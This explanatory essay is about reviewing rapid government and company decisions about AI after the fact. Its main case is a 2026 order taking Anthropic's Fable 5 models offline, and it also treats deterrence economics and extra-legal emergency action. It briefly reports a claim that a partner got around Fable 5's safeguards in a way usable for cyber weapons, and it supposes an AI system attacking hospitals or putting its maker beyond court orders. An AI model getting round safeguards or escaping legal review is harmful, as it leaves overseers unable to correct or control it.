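# After-the-fact review of rapid decisions about AI: inquiries, inspectors general, courts and audits

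## What after-the-fact review is and who carries it out

In after-the-fact review, a body other than the one that made a decision examines it, usually after it has been carried out. On June 12, 2026, US officials telephoned Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and gave it ninety minutes to take two of its newest models offline, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A written export-control order followed that evening, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access. Officials didn't need approval from a judge or Congress, so any outside review could only come later.

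The order was a rapid AI action, meaning a decision about an AI system that a government or an AI company makes in hours or days, without the usual prior approval. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one that the company took immediately after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It now expects staff to pause an activity if its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within thirty minutes that the alarm is false.

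Rapid decisions leave little time for the checks that normally come first, such as notice, a hearing or a second opinion. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Limited information is a reason both to give officials some latitude at the time and to review their decision once more is known.

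### The four reviewers

Four kinds of body do most of this work, and their powers differ a good deal.

| Reviewer | Who starts it | What it can compel | Usual length | Can it undo the act? | Can it punish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission of inquiry | Usually the government | Testimony and documents, if it has statutory powers | About three years in the UK | No | No |
| Inspector general | The inspector general, the legislature, the president or a statute | Department records; documents by subpoena | Months to years | No | Not directly, but findings can lead to dismissal or prosecution |
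| Court | A person or company that sues | A legal defense of the decision, often with records | Days for a temporary order, years for a final ruling | Yes | Not in judicial review; that takes a separate trial |
| Audit body | The auditor, on a schedule, at random or after a complaint | Accounts and records | Months | No | No |

A commission of inquiry is a temporary body that establishes what happened and recommends changes. The Institute for Government's *Public inquiries* explains that in Britain a minister sets up the inquiry, picks its chair and writes its terms of reference, meaning the questions it must answer. The minister may also remove the chair or end the inquiry, though no minister has ever done either. The government that made a decision therefore often chooses whether an inquiry will examine it, and on which points. A few laws, such as Canada's federal Emergencies Act, make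 an inquiry compulsory. But the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Emergencies and the Rule of Learning*, a commentary from the first months of COVID-19, found no requirement for an independent review in any provincial or territorial emergency statute.

British inquiries under the Inquiries Act 2005 can force witnesses to testify and hand over evidence. Inquiries outside the Act rely on cooperation, although ministers can convert them, as they did with the inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon computer system. Completed inquiries launched since 1990 took just over three years on average. The quickest, into ministers' conduct in the Hinduja affair, took 45 days, and the slowest, into a group of hospital deaths, took more than thirteen years. Preparation takes much of the time. The inquiry into undercover policing held its opening session five years after it was announced. More time passes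 at the end, when the chair sends warning letters to the people the report will criticize and waits for their replies. A police investigation into the same events can also delay an inquiry, because witnesses fear incriminating themselves.

An inspector general is a permanent official inside a government department who investigates it and reports to its head and to the legislature. The United States had seventy in July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's primer *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). They can open reviews on their own initiative, access the department's records directly, subpoena documents and put people under oath. The head of the department generally cannot stop them, except in a handful of agencies where the head can do so for reasons such as national security. These include the Departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security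 and the Treasury, but not the Commerce Department, which issued the June order.

The outcome of an inspector general's review depends on its type. An audit typically covers a whole program and an inspection one part of it or one site, and both end in recommendations that the department may ignore. An investigation examines a person's conduct and can lead to dismissal, a bar on government contracts or prosecution. These reviews have no general deadline, and large ones can take more than a year. An inspector general who finds a serious or flagrant problem reports it at once to the head of the department in a "seven-day letter", which the head must send unaltered to Congress within seven days. The main weakness of this system is that a president can remove an inspector general without Congress's consent, after giving it thirty days' written notice and a substantive reason.

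Judicial review is a court's ruling on whether a government decision was lawful. A court cannot start a review itself. Someone harmed by the decision has to sue, which leaves out people who never learn of the decision or cannot afford the case. Unlike the other reviewers, a court can cancel the decision, or suspend it within days while the case runs. Final rulings take far longer. *Human Rights and Judicial Review in Times of Emergency or Crisis* (Rytter, 2025) discusses the case of migrants whom Italy detained on the island of Lampedusa in 2011. The European Court of Human Rights gave its final judgment in December 2016.

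An audit checks records and spending against rules. Its strength is that it happens regularly, so officials can expect one whether or not anybody complains. Auditors sometimes examine other reviewers. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into government-funded inquiries* (2018) covered, among others, the inquiry into failures at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust, which ran from June 2010 to February 2013. Audits are an awkward fit for rapid AI decisions because a letter ordering a company to withdraw a model costs the government almost nothing, so a check of spending would miss it. An auditor would have to check whether the department had followed its own procedures, which is possible only if it had some.

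Inquiries, inspectors general, courts and audits exist mainly to examine governments. Inspectors general can follow public money to contractors and grantees, and courts hear suits against companies, but none of the four has a standing duty to review an AI company's decision to pause a model or keep it running.

### Five jobs

After-the-fact review can serve at least five purposes. It can act as a deterrent, when decision-makers behave differently because they expect to be judged. It can correct harm by reversing a decision or compensating the people it hurt. It can find facts, and it can teach lessons that improve the response to the next emergency. It can also legitimate what officials did, by persuading the public or settling in law that it was acceptable.

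A review that does one of its jobs well may not do the others well. A clear example is the review of Sweden's response to the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, which struck coasts where many Swedes were on holiday. *Judging Emergencies in the Aftermath* (Ericson, 2025) describes it in detail. The government appointed a commission on January 13, 2005, within three weeks of the disaster. The commission found that the government offices had no crisis organization and that several senior managers at the Foreign Ministry took more than 24 hours to come in to work. It held the prime minister responsible for the failings of the government offices. The fact-finding was thorough, and Sweden also learned from it. The country created a central crisis function, and in 2009 it merged several bodies into a new civil contingencies agency.

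The commission criticized particular acts and named the people responsible, but it chose to concentrate on improving the system rather than on individual sanctions. A Swedish minister reading the report would have learned a lot about running a crisis office and had little to fear beyond bad publicity. Even its lessons had uneven results. The commission also asked for a review of the constitutional rules on peacetime emergencies, but by late 2025 a bill was still before parliament, and new rules were not expected before 2027.

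Sweden also has a case in which the first review made it harder to establish the facts. In the early 1980s the government set up a commission, which included politicians, to deal with foreign submarines in Swedish waters. In 2001 a later inquiry concluded that a former foreign and defense minister had named the Soviet Union as the intruder in 1983 without complete evidence and based on a political judgment. It also found that the government had in effect given up its own responsibility by handing the matter to politicians on a commission.

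A review costs more when one body has to do several jobs. The average cost of a British inquiry rose from £8.2 million in 2005–2014 to £69.4 million over the following decade, and the Institute for Government puts this down partly to inquiries trying to assign blame, learn lessons and commemorate victims at once.

### Deference, remedy and mootness

Three legal ideas explain how a reviewer with real power can still leave a decision standing.

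Deference is a court's practice of accepting the government's judgment instead of forming its own. Rytter gives four reasons for courts to defer more in an emergency: the stakes are high, action is urgent, protecting the nation is the government's first responsibility, and the government has expertise that judges lack. He thinks courts should defer most on whether a threat exists, which is a question of fact and prediction, less on whether the response was proportionate or discriminatory, and least on procedure, such as whether the affected person got a fair hearing. He finds that European judges roughly follow this pattern in practice.

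The Lampedusa case shows how much circumstances can affect a court's judgment. A lower chamber of the European Court had ruled for the migrants on their conditions of detention. The Grand Chamber took into account the "situation of extreme difficulty" facing Italy and found no inhuman or degrading treatment, although it called the conditions far from ideal. But the same court set a limit when Denmark made refugees wait three years before they could apply for their families to join them. It accepted that a mass influx could justify a temporary delay, but not one of three years.

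A remedy is what a successful challenger gets, which may be money, an order that stops or reverses the act, or only a declaration that the act was unlawful. A declaration is of little use to a company that lost its customers two years earlier, and it may barely affect the official who signed the original order.

Under the rule of mootness, a court drops a case because the dispute is over. Rapid actions are prone to this because they often end as quickly as they begin. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, as saying the June order was on "very shaky legal ground". The government lifted the order after nineteen days of private negotiation, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, and after that a judge had no order to strike down. American courts make an exception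 for disputes that are likely to recur and always end too soon for a lawsuit. A claim for money can also keep a case going, though governments have broad legal protection against such claims.

### Deterrence or ratification

Deterrence is the effect of review on decisions officials have not yet made. Ratification is approval after the act, by a statute, ruling or report, that makes the act lawful or acceptable. The question is whether after-the-fact review of fast decisions mostly produces deterrence or ratification.

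If review deters bad decisions, officials should change their behavior before any review takes place. Those who expect close scrutiny should issue fewer and narrower orders, set end dates, consult lawyers early and record reasons that would hold up under review. Departments that face stricter review should behave better than similar departments that do not. A ruling against one official should make others more careful, so fewer officials should repeat the same conduct in the next emergency.

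If review only ratifies decisions, we would expect officials to act much the same whether or not they anticipate a review. Adverse findings would be rare, or would come after the measure had ended and have no consequences for anyone. Legislatures would pass laws authorizing what officials had already done. The practice would return in the next crisis, with the earlier approval as a precedent. Officials might well produce more paperwork, but it would justify decisions they had already made.

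Ericson accepts that people in power who expect a review have a reason to obey the law, but warns that constant scrutiny can make an organization too afraid to make necessary decisions. A drop in rapid actions could therefore be good or bad, since some of the actions not taken may have been justified.

The harder difficulty is that a prevented abuse leaves no record, since nobody sues over or investigates an order that an official drafted and then threw away. Counting rulings can therefore be very misleading. Suppose that officials left to themselves would issue 100 emergency orders a year, 30 of them unlawful. In one country, officials drop 25 of the unlawful orders because they fear the courts. The courts strike down the other 5 and uphold 93 percent of the 75 orders issued. In another country, officials have no such fear and issue all 100 orders. Deferential judges strike down 7 and so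 also uphold 93 percent, but 23 unlawful orders a year remain in force.

A high approval rate therefore cannot settle the question by itself. Better evidence comes from cases where the chance of review rose or fell for reasons unrelated to officials' behavior, so researchers can compare conduct before and after the change. Internal papers also help when they record what officials wanted to do and why they held back.

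## When the prospect of review should change a decision

Gary Becker published the standard economic model of deterrence in 1968, and others later extended it to cover mistaken verdicts. In this model, a potential offender weighs the gain from an offense against the expected penalty. An official tempted to misuse an emergency power faces much the same choice, so the model can show which features of a review matter and how they combine.

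### The deterrence condition

Suppose an official who can order an AI company to withdraw a model is tempted to abuse that power, say to punish the company for criticizing the government. The official would gain B from the abuse, which might be a promotion or a superior's gratitude. After a review, the official may face a sanction S, such as dismissal or a fine, measured in the same units as B.

The model has three remaining variables. The probability that an official is sanctioned after an abusive order is p_a. The probability that an honest official is sanctioned because the order turned out badly is p_g. The share of the sanction that still matters to the official when it arrives is d, which is 1 for an immediate sanction and might be 0.5 for one that arrives years later.

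An abusive order is then worth B − p_a × S × d to the official. An honest order brings no private gain and still carries some risk, so it is worth −p_g × S × d. The official does better by staying honest when the second amount is larger than the first, which happens when

(p_a − p_g) × S × d > B

Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, derive the same condition for theft, but without the delay. A thief weighs the loot against a fine that is discounted by the chance of acquitting the guilty plus the chance of convicting the innocent.

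The subtraction is there because an official who might be punished either way has less reason to behave well. If reviewers punished every official whose order ended badly, whatever the motive, p_a and p_g would be equal, the left side would be zero, and no sanction would be harsh enough to discourage abuse.

The numbers below are invented, and show how two systems of review would work on the same temptation.

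| | Weak review | Strong review |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from abuse, B | 10 | 10 |
| Sanction, S | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of sanction after abuse, p_a | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Chance of sanction after an honest order, p_g | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Share of the sanction that still matters, d | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Deterrent effect, (p_a − p_g) × S × d | 2 | 20 |
| Expected cost to an honest official, p_g × S × d | 1 | 4 |

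Abuse is worthwhile to the abuser under the weak system, because 2 is less than 10, but not under the strong one. The weak system may still look respectable from outside. Half of all abusive orders lead to a review, 40 percent of those reviews find the abuse, and 30 percent of those findings lead to a sanction, so only 6 percent of abusive orders lead to a sanction.

The weak system is hard to repair with a single change. If a review followed every order, both probabilities would double and the deterrent effect would rise from 2 to 4. Removing the delay instead would also raise it to 4, and doing both would raise it to 8, which is still too low. A harsher sanction could be enough by itself, but S would have to exceed 500.

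The model can't supply the real numbers. Nobody knows the chance that an official who abuses a rapid AI action will suffer for it, and the official's decision depends on their own guess, which may be far off. The model also assumes that the official knows the act is abusive. Someone who sincerely believes a bad order is justified will expect a reviewer to agree, so p_a won't enter their calculation.

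### Which reviewer can change which number

The chance of a review depends mostly on who can start one. Auditors who pick cases at random or on a schedule make review predictable, so researchers have been able to test its effect with randomly assigned audits. Inspectors general can also raise the chance of review themselves, while courts and most commissions of inquiry depend on someone else to start the process.

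Reviewers need evidence to find abuse. Inspectors general and commissions with statutory powers are well placed to get it, while courts that defer to the government are less likely to find abuse. Rizzolli and Stanca point out that a higher burden of proof convicts fewer innocent people but lets more guilty ones escape. Better evidence reduces both kinds of mistake, so reformers who want more deterrence without more unfairness should care more about record-keeping than about the burden of proof.

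None of the four reviewers can impose the sanction as part of its review. The 0.3 in the example stands for this last step, which the reviewer mostly does not control. A legislature can also remove the sanction by passing an indemnity, a law that frees officials from liability.

If d is 0.5 after a three-year inquiry, about the average length in Britain, each year of waiting removes roughly a fifth of the sanction's remaining weight. At that rate, a one-year review would have a d of about 0.8, the same as in the strong system.

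Courts can also shrink B, which the formula does not show. An official has little reason to issue an abusive order if he expects a judge to suspend it before he gains anything from it. With the weak system's other numbers unchanged, courts would have to suspend more than eight in ten abusive orders this early before abuse stopped being worthwhile. Suspension helps less when the official gets what he wants on the first day, for instance by frightening a company's customers or investors.

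### The cost to honest officials

Suppose a real emergency arises and an official would be right to order a model offline. The official personally gains little from giving the order, perhaps 3 units of credit and professional pride. Under weak review, the expected burden on the official is 1 unit, so the official acts. Under strong review it is 4 units, so an official who thinks only of the personal consequences does nothing. Strong review prevents the abuse, but it also prevents a justified order.

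Outcome bias among reviewers could raise p_g in the strong system from 0.05 to 0.20. Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the official knew at the time. The deterrent effect would then fall from 20 to 8, making abuse worthwhile again, and the expected penalty for an honest official would rise to 16, making honest officials more timid.

Part of the remedy is to review inaction too. The Swedish commission on the 2004 tsunami criticized senior managers for coming in to work late. An official who expects such criticism can't treat doing nothing as the safe choice.

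A basic version of the theory treats punishing the innocent and failing to punish the guilty as equally damaging to deterrence. Rizzolli and Stanca argue that punishing the innocent does more damage when people dislike risk. An innocent person has no stolen money to offset a fine, so the same fine hurts them more than it hurts a thief. In their two laboratory experiments, participants chose whether to steal from one another under different chances of mistaken verdicts. Both kinds of mistake weakened deterrence, and punishing the innocent weakened it more. But the difference disappeared when the researchers held constant the expected benefit of stealing, adjusted for dislike of risk. Ordinary caution about risk was therefore enough to explain the result, without any special aversion to injustice. For government decisions, the experiments support only the shape of the model, since stealing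 in a laboratory is very different from signing an emergency order.

Rizzolli and Stanca also discuss an objection by another economist, who thinks that mistakes about who committed a crime don't weaken deterrence. On this view, a man may be accused of somebody else's burglary whether or not he commits one himself, so the risk gives him no reason to commit one. This argument probably has little bearing on officials, because the signature on an order normally settles who issued it, and reviewers are more likely to misjudge whether the order was an abuse.

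### Judging afterwards or approving beforehand

The deterrence condition assumes that judgment comes after the act. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, offers a way to decide whether it should. The article compares making people pay for harm they have caused with setting safety rules in advance. The choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the wrongdoer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. For a rapid AI action, prior approval by a judge would correspond to regulation, and after-the-fact review to liability.

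Shavell favors liability where the people who run an activity understand it better than the regulator. AI companies fit that description fairly well. In *Restraining ChatGPT*, Sarel (2023) applies the four tests to the chatbot and concludes that developers probably know more than regulators about which precautions exist and what they cost.

Officials who act against a company do less well on this test. A department may have secret intelligence that no judge has seen, but the June 2026 order depended on a technical fact about Anthropic's own product. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had got around the Fable 5 model's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow gap that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities the government already knew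 about. A judge who heard both sides before the order might not have settled the dispute, but would at least have known it existed.

After-the-fact review is a weaker deterrent when officials can't pay for the harm they cause. Lawyers call a wrongdoer judgment-proof if he doesn't have enough assets to compensate his victims in full. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for advanced AI, cites studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence that this problem distorts behavior. Officials are an extreme example, because shutting down a successful model can cost a company far more than any civil servant owns. If the treasury pays instead, the official loses no money. Financial penalties can therefore do little to deter officials, which leaves dismissal, disqualification and prison.

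AI companies are richer, but the amount they can pay is also limited. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, observe that a court can't extract more than a company has. A developer has no extra financial reason to avoid a disaster ten times larger than one that would bankrupt it.

Court review also depends on whether anyone sues. Shavell gives three reasons why victims may not: the harm is spread thinly over many people, it appears so late that the evidence is stale, or nobody can tell who caused it. An order to withdraw a model does serious harm to one company and slight harm to many users, few of whom will hire a lawyer over losing a chatbot for a few weeks. The company has the money and motive to sue, but it may need the same officials' goodwill for its next product. That doesn't always stop a company from suing. Anthropic was already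 fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court when the June order arrived, but it resolved that order by negotiation.

Evidence about AI also becomes outdated quickly. Sarel notes that a system may have learned the right answer by the time a case is filed, and proving the earlier fault would then take elaborate reverse engineering. The same difficulty would arise in a dispute about safeguards that the company has since fixed.

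Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because regulators have to check people who have done nothing wrong, whereas courts spend time only on cases in which harm has occurred. Shavell returned to this advantage in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012). It matters less here because rapid AI actions are rare. Having a duty judge approve each one would cost very little, and the main drawback would be delay. Even an hour may be too long if an AI system is attacking hospitals, but it may be easy to spare if the problem is a weakness that nobody has yet exploited.

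Two of the four tests, ability to pay and the likelihood of a suit, count against relying on later review alone, and the case for prior approval is stronger when there is time for it. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), explains that neither method is sufficient alone because regulators don't know enough about the risk, and liability is too weak when people expect to escape a suit or be unable to pay.

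A quick approval followed by a full review would combine the two. Sarel warns that in such combinations a regulator may do less because it assumes that lawsuits will deter the wrongdoer. A duty judge might likewise approve a doubtful order, expecting another court to examine it properly later, and that court might then defer to the first judge.

Scholars of AI law disagree about whether regulation or liability should lead. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they could have only one, and see lawsuits mainly as a way to fill gaps. A commentary published by LawAI argues that liability should do more than that, because it makes developers bear the cost of the risks they create for other people. The argument partly applies to officials too, since the person who signs a withdrawal order doesn't share the company's losses. But it is much harder to shift those losses onto an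 individual, who may be unable to pay them (the judgment-proof problem).

### Where the model breaks down

Review can't correct a mistake that has caused irreversible harm, but the prospect of a penalty may still deter people from causing such harm, as prison can discourage murder. Deterrence fails when the harm is so great that no court could enforce a penalty to match.

Another LawAI post describes a proposal to award punitive damages after smaller accidents that came close to a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careless practice causes 1,000 small accidents for every disaster costing $1 trillion. Punitive damages of $1 billion for each small accident would make developers pay the disaster's full expected cost in advance. The post acknowledges that this would do nothing if the disaster came without smaller accidents first.

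If an AI system is about to do permanent damage, government officials should be able to issue an order at once and explain themselves later. But if the order itself would do permanent damage, for example by destroying a small company, there is a strong case for reviewing it first. A compromise is to let the order take effect immediately but lapse within days unless a judge extends it.

Secrecy lowers the first number in the chain. If only one abusive order in twenty led to a review, instead of one in two, the weak system's deterrent effect would fall from 2 to 0.2, and S would have to exceed 5,000 to make up for it. The June order shows how close a rapid AI action can come to such secrecy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes it as a secret letter issued without warning, and Bloomberg published the text only on June 16, four days later. The public knew about the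 order sooner because Anthropic announced it, and a US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg. Anthropic could hardly have hidden the disappearance of two widely used models. A similar letter about an unreleased model, sent to a company that preferred to keep quiet, might never become public.

Officials who have left office are hard to penalize for a different reason: they can no longer be dismissed. A three-year inquiry will often end after the officials it examines have left. Shavell makes a similar point about businesses, which may have closed by the time a victim is ready to sue. The problem is worst near the end of a term, when d for any career penalty is close to zero and the official knows it. Criminal liability and bars on future public work still apply after a resignation, so they suit this case better than dismissal.

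Review fails most seriously when the act under review gives the actor power over the reviewer. A milder form of this already exists, since a British minister can end an inquiry and a US president can remove an inspector general. Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts are harder for an industry to capture than a single agency, because there are many of them in different states, but they add that rich companies may be able to influence several at once.

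In an extreme case, an official might use an emergency order to take control of an AI system that gives the government a decisive advantage over its opponents, including the judges and legislators who would review the order. If the official sees an even chance that this will put him beyond any review, the strong review system's p_a falls from 0.30 to 0.15, and its deterrent effect falls from 20 to 8, below the gain of 10. The gain would presumably be larger too, since it now includes power over the reviewers.

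Heavier sanctions are a poor way to stop an official from disabling a reviewer, because the more the official has to fear from a review, the more they have to gain by disabling the reviewer. Several independent reviewers help, since the official would need to overcome all of them. Requiring prior approval helps more, because it comes before the act has changed who holds power. The same reasoning applies to a company whose AI system might one day make court orders against the company unenforceable.

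### Deterrence without formal punishment

The analysis so far counts only formal sanctions, but officials also care about their reputation and their next job, and a critical report can damage both even if nobody is dismissed. In the weak system, an abusive official has a 0.20 chance of an adverse finding, and an honest one a chance of about 0.07. If such a finding by itself does 70 units of damage to reputation and career prospects, and that damage arrives as late as the formal sanction, it adds about 4.7 to the deterrent effect, for a total of 6.7. If the story breaks within months and d is 0.9, it adds 8.4, for a total of 10.4, which is just enough to make abuse not worthwhile.

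Bad publicity works this way only if it falls more heavily on abusive officials than on honest ones. If both are equally likely to be investigated, the unpleasantness of an investigation doesn't affect the choice between abuse and honest conduct. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that the threat of long litigation can powerfully shape what companies do. That is plausible, but some of the effect may be that companies avoid anything that attracts lawsuits, including useful work.

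An official's reputation also depends on who is judging it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, according to Rozenshtein, and superiors' approval may help an official more than a critical report hurts. Career pressure will therefore be strongest where promotions depend on people outside the political fight, such as professional civil servants.

Writing reasons may be the most promising of the informal pressures because it takes effect when the decision is made. An official who has to explain an order in writing must find a lawful purpose and some evidence for it, and will probably show a draft to a lawyer. The document later helps reviewers tell honest officials from dishonest ones. It shows what an honest official knew at the time, which lowers p_g, and gives investigators a record against which to test a dishonest one, which raises p_a.

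Officials can adapt to this as well. Schlanger's *Second Best Damage Action Deterrence* starts from the fact that people who face damages suits can reduce their exposure in ways other than taking more care. An official can write down a pretext, or give the instruction by telephone and leave no reasons. A rule that an emergency order lapses unless written reasons follow within a day would address the telephone instruction. A pretext is harder to catch, and a reviewer would need internal messages from before the order to expose it.

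## Acting outside the law and seeking approval afterwards

Some officials break the law because they believe the public needs them to and there is no time to change it. *Chaos and Rules* (Gross, 2003), written soon after the September 11 attacks, argues that an official may act illegally in extreme danger, but must admit it openly and let the public decide whether to approve the act or punish it. Gross calls this the "extra-legal measures" model. It relies heavily on after-the-fact review, because the official's fate depends entirely on the public's later judgment.

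### Breaking the law openly

The argument begins with the claims that serious emergencies call for extraordinary measures, that constitutional objections have rarely stopped a government that thought it needed such measures, and that emergency powers tend to stay in the law after the emergency ends.

If these claims are right, both usual approaches fail. One is to apply the same law in a crisis as in calm times. Gross considers this naive or hypocritical, because officials will break the law anyway and then deny it. The other is to bend the law, by passing emergency statutes or by having judges read exceptions into people's rights. That is more flexible, but governments can easily manipulate it, and the exceptions outlast the crisis.

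He concludes that the law should keep its ordinary prohibitions, and that an official who has to break one should do so openly, without claiming that the act is legal. His example is a suspect in police custody who has hidden a bomb in a shopping mall and won't say where. The ban on torture stays absolute. If the police torture the suspect anyway, they must admit it, and the public then decides what happens to them. It can demand resignations, prosecutions or damages, or it can approve the act, for example through an indemnity law, a pardon or the re-election of a president who ordered it. If the public does nothing, the officials remain liable. Approval need not make the act lawful, and the victim may still be able to claim compensation.

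Gross's approach is stricter than that of John Locke, who in the seventeenth century allowed rulers to act against the law for the public good. Locke assumed that the people had consented in advance, and their only remedy for abuse was revolution. Gross wants explicit approval, after the fact, for each particular act.

Thomas Jefferson came close to this in practice. After a British frigate attacked the American ship *Chesapeake* while Congress was in recess, he bought munitions with money Congress had not granted, and then asked it to approve the spending. He was less open about the Louisiana Purchase of 1803. In a private letter, he wrote that it went beyond the Constitution and that Congress would have to ratify it.

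### Why uncertainty should deter

An official who breaks the law can't be sure of approval afterwards. The public may decide that the danger was smaller than the official thought, or that the law protected something too important to violate. It may simply judge wrongly. Gross argues that this risk will discourage officials from breaking the law casually, but will not stop them when the stakes are high enough. The worse the violation, the less confident of approval they should be. He adds two milder restraints, the unease of doing something plainly illegal and the knowledge that they will have to justify it in public.

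The weakness of this argument is that uncertainty may stop an honest official and leave an abusive one undeterred because, as in the deterrence model, the honest official gains little personally from acting. Gross's proposal works only if the public rejects abuses much more often than justified acts, or if honest officials care enough about the lives at stake to accept the risk. Gross relies partly on the second possibility, drawing on the philosopher Michael Walzer, whose "moral politician" does a necessary wrong and admits that it was wrong.

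He also thinks the model protects ordinary law. Judges can interpret rights generously if they know that officials could still break the law in a catastrophe. A court that upholds an emergency measure creates a precedent, as Justice Robert Jackson warned in his dissent in *Korematsu v. United States*, the 1944 case on the wartime removal of Japanese Americans. A crime that the public forgives creates no legal precedent, but Gross concedes that it creates a political one, since the next official will remember that the last one was forgiven.

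### Objections

Government lawbreaking may teach everyone else to disrespect the law. Gross replies that an official who confesses at least acknowledges the rule, whereas one who stretches it teaches people that a government can make anything legal. This is persuasive as long as officials confess, but Gross admits in a footnote that nothing in the model stops an official from breaking the duty of openness too.

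He has more trouble with an objection based on his own history of emergency powers. He shows that emergency measures spread into normal times, yet his model depends on keeping emergencies and normal times apart. He answers that officials will use such measures less often if they have to break the law to do so, so fewer will spread. The model also sets no limit on what the public may approve. Here he falls back on a remark by the American judge Learned Hand that no constitution can save a people who have stopped caring about liberty.

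David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher at the University of Toronto, argues in *The Constitution of Law* (2006) that law can govern emergencies. He thinks legislatures, officials and judges can design procedures that keep emergency powers within legal principles. One example is Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission, where lawyers with security clearance could challenge secret evidence. He is as worried as Gross about sham legality, and the two disagree mainly on whether a legal system under pressure can avoid it. Dyzenhaus uses the term "grey holes" for cases in which detainees get some legal procedure but too little to protect them. He thinks these may be worse than having no law at all, because they make the government's conduct look lawful.

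Dyzenhaus also objects that approval would become routine. Officials would learn that they could act, confess and be pardoned by a frightened or grateful public, so their power would in effect be unlimited and approval only a formality. The 2003 article already contains a partial answer, that the public judges each act separately and may approve only part of it. Whether the public would do so is a historical question.

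Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, raise the opposite objection. According to *Executive Overreach*, de Ruiter's master's thesis at Leiden University, their book *The Executive Unbound* (2010) argues that legislatures and courts are too slow and know too little to manage a crisis, so they will hand power to the executive whatever the constitution requires. Restraint on the executive comes from politics and public opinion, which prevent the worst abuses, and courts and Congress can do no better. If they are right, formal review adds little deterrence, and an official has no need to confess to a crime, because voters will judge the policy whether or not it was legal.

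Gross also thinks the public is the main restraint, but he wants its judgment to have legal consequences, so that rejection could mean standing trial or having to pay damages as well as losing an election.

But public opinion does little to protect unpopular people. Voters may approve an illegal act that harms only a disliked minority, or a single AI company. De Ruiter also notes that governments fighting COVID-19 in 2020 banned protests and censored news, which limited the public's ability to judge them. This is a weaker objection to a theory in which the public judges after the crisis, provided the restrictions end.

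### Captain Little and the private bills

The early United States had a system much like the extra-legal measures model. Donahue (2025) describes a "law of officers", inherited from England and the colonies, which made officials personally liable for duties the law gave them and did not accept a superior's illegal order as a defense.

During the undeclared naval war with France at the end of the 1790s, Congress authorized the seizure of ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams went further and told his captains to seize ships sailing to or from them. Captain George Little of the USS *Boston* helped to capture the *Flying Fish*, a Danish-flagged merchant ship that had come from a French port. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804) the Supreme Court unanimously upheld an award of damages against him. Chief Justice John Marshall admitted that he had first been inclined to excuse the captain,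 but he concluded that a president's instructions could not legalize a trespass.

In January 1807 Congress repaid Little's damages, interest and costs from the Treasury. The court had ruled his act illegal, and Congress then decided that an officer who had acted in good faith should not pay for it. Gross treats the case as a model and stresses that Little could not have counted on being repaid.

Pfander and Hunt (2010), in *Public Wrongs and Private Bills*, suggest that he could have been fairly confident. They looked for cases in which officers petitioned Congress for a private bill, a statute for one person's benefit, and found a practice of "relatively routine indemnification". An officer acting in good faith therefore faced less risk than the ruling in *Little v. Barreme* suggests, which weakens the claim that uncertainty was what restrained officers. But Congress still decided whether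 each officer had acted within his duties, so one who had used the navy's guns in a personal feud had less reason to hope for indemnification.

Some officers also waited a long time for approval. In New Orleans in early 1815, General Andrew Jackson ignored a writ of habeas corpus (a court order to justify a prisoner's detention) and jailed the judge who had issued it. The judge fined him $1,000 for contempt. President James Madison refused to ratify Jackson's actions, and Jackson paid the fine himself. Congress repaid it with interest twenty-nine years later, after he had served two terms as president.

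### Lincoln and the Indemnity Act of 1863

When the Civil War began in April 1861, Congress was not in session. Abraham Lincoln blockaded Southern ports, enlarged the army and suspended habeas corpus without waiting for it to meet. On July 4 he told Congress that he had taken these measures "whether strictly legal or not", trusting it to ratify them. On August 6 Congress approved his actions concerning the armed forces and the militia.

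Lincoln's message is probably the most famous example of a leader asking for approval afterwards, but it was only partly a confession. He added that he believed he had done nothing beyond the powers of Congress, and in 1864 he wrote that necessity could make an otherwise unconstitutional measure lawful. Later presidents have preferred this second argument and, as Gross acknowledges, have almost always claimed that the Constitution gave them the power they used. Claiming the power does them no harm, whereas a confession might do them a great deal. The officials who ordered Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 likewise relied on export-control law and did not admit to breaking any. A theory that starts with officials admitting they broke the law doesn't apply in such cases.

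The August 1861 approval did not settle the question of the military arrests, and people who had been arrested began to sue. Randall (1922), in *Indemnity Act of 1863*, describes the case of Pierce Butler of Philadelphia, whom the government held for about a month on suspicion of taking a Confederate commission. Butler sued Simon Cameron, the former secretary of war, for assault and false imprisonment. Lincoln adopted the arrest as his own act and had a government lawyer defend Cameron. The case went no further. Edwin Stanton, Cameron's successor, reportedly said that if such prosecutions succeeded he would be in prison for a thousand years.

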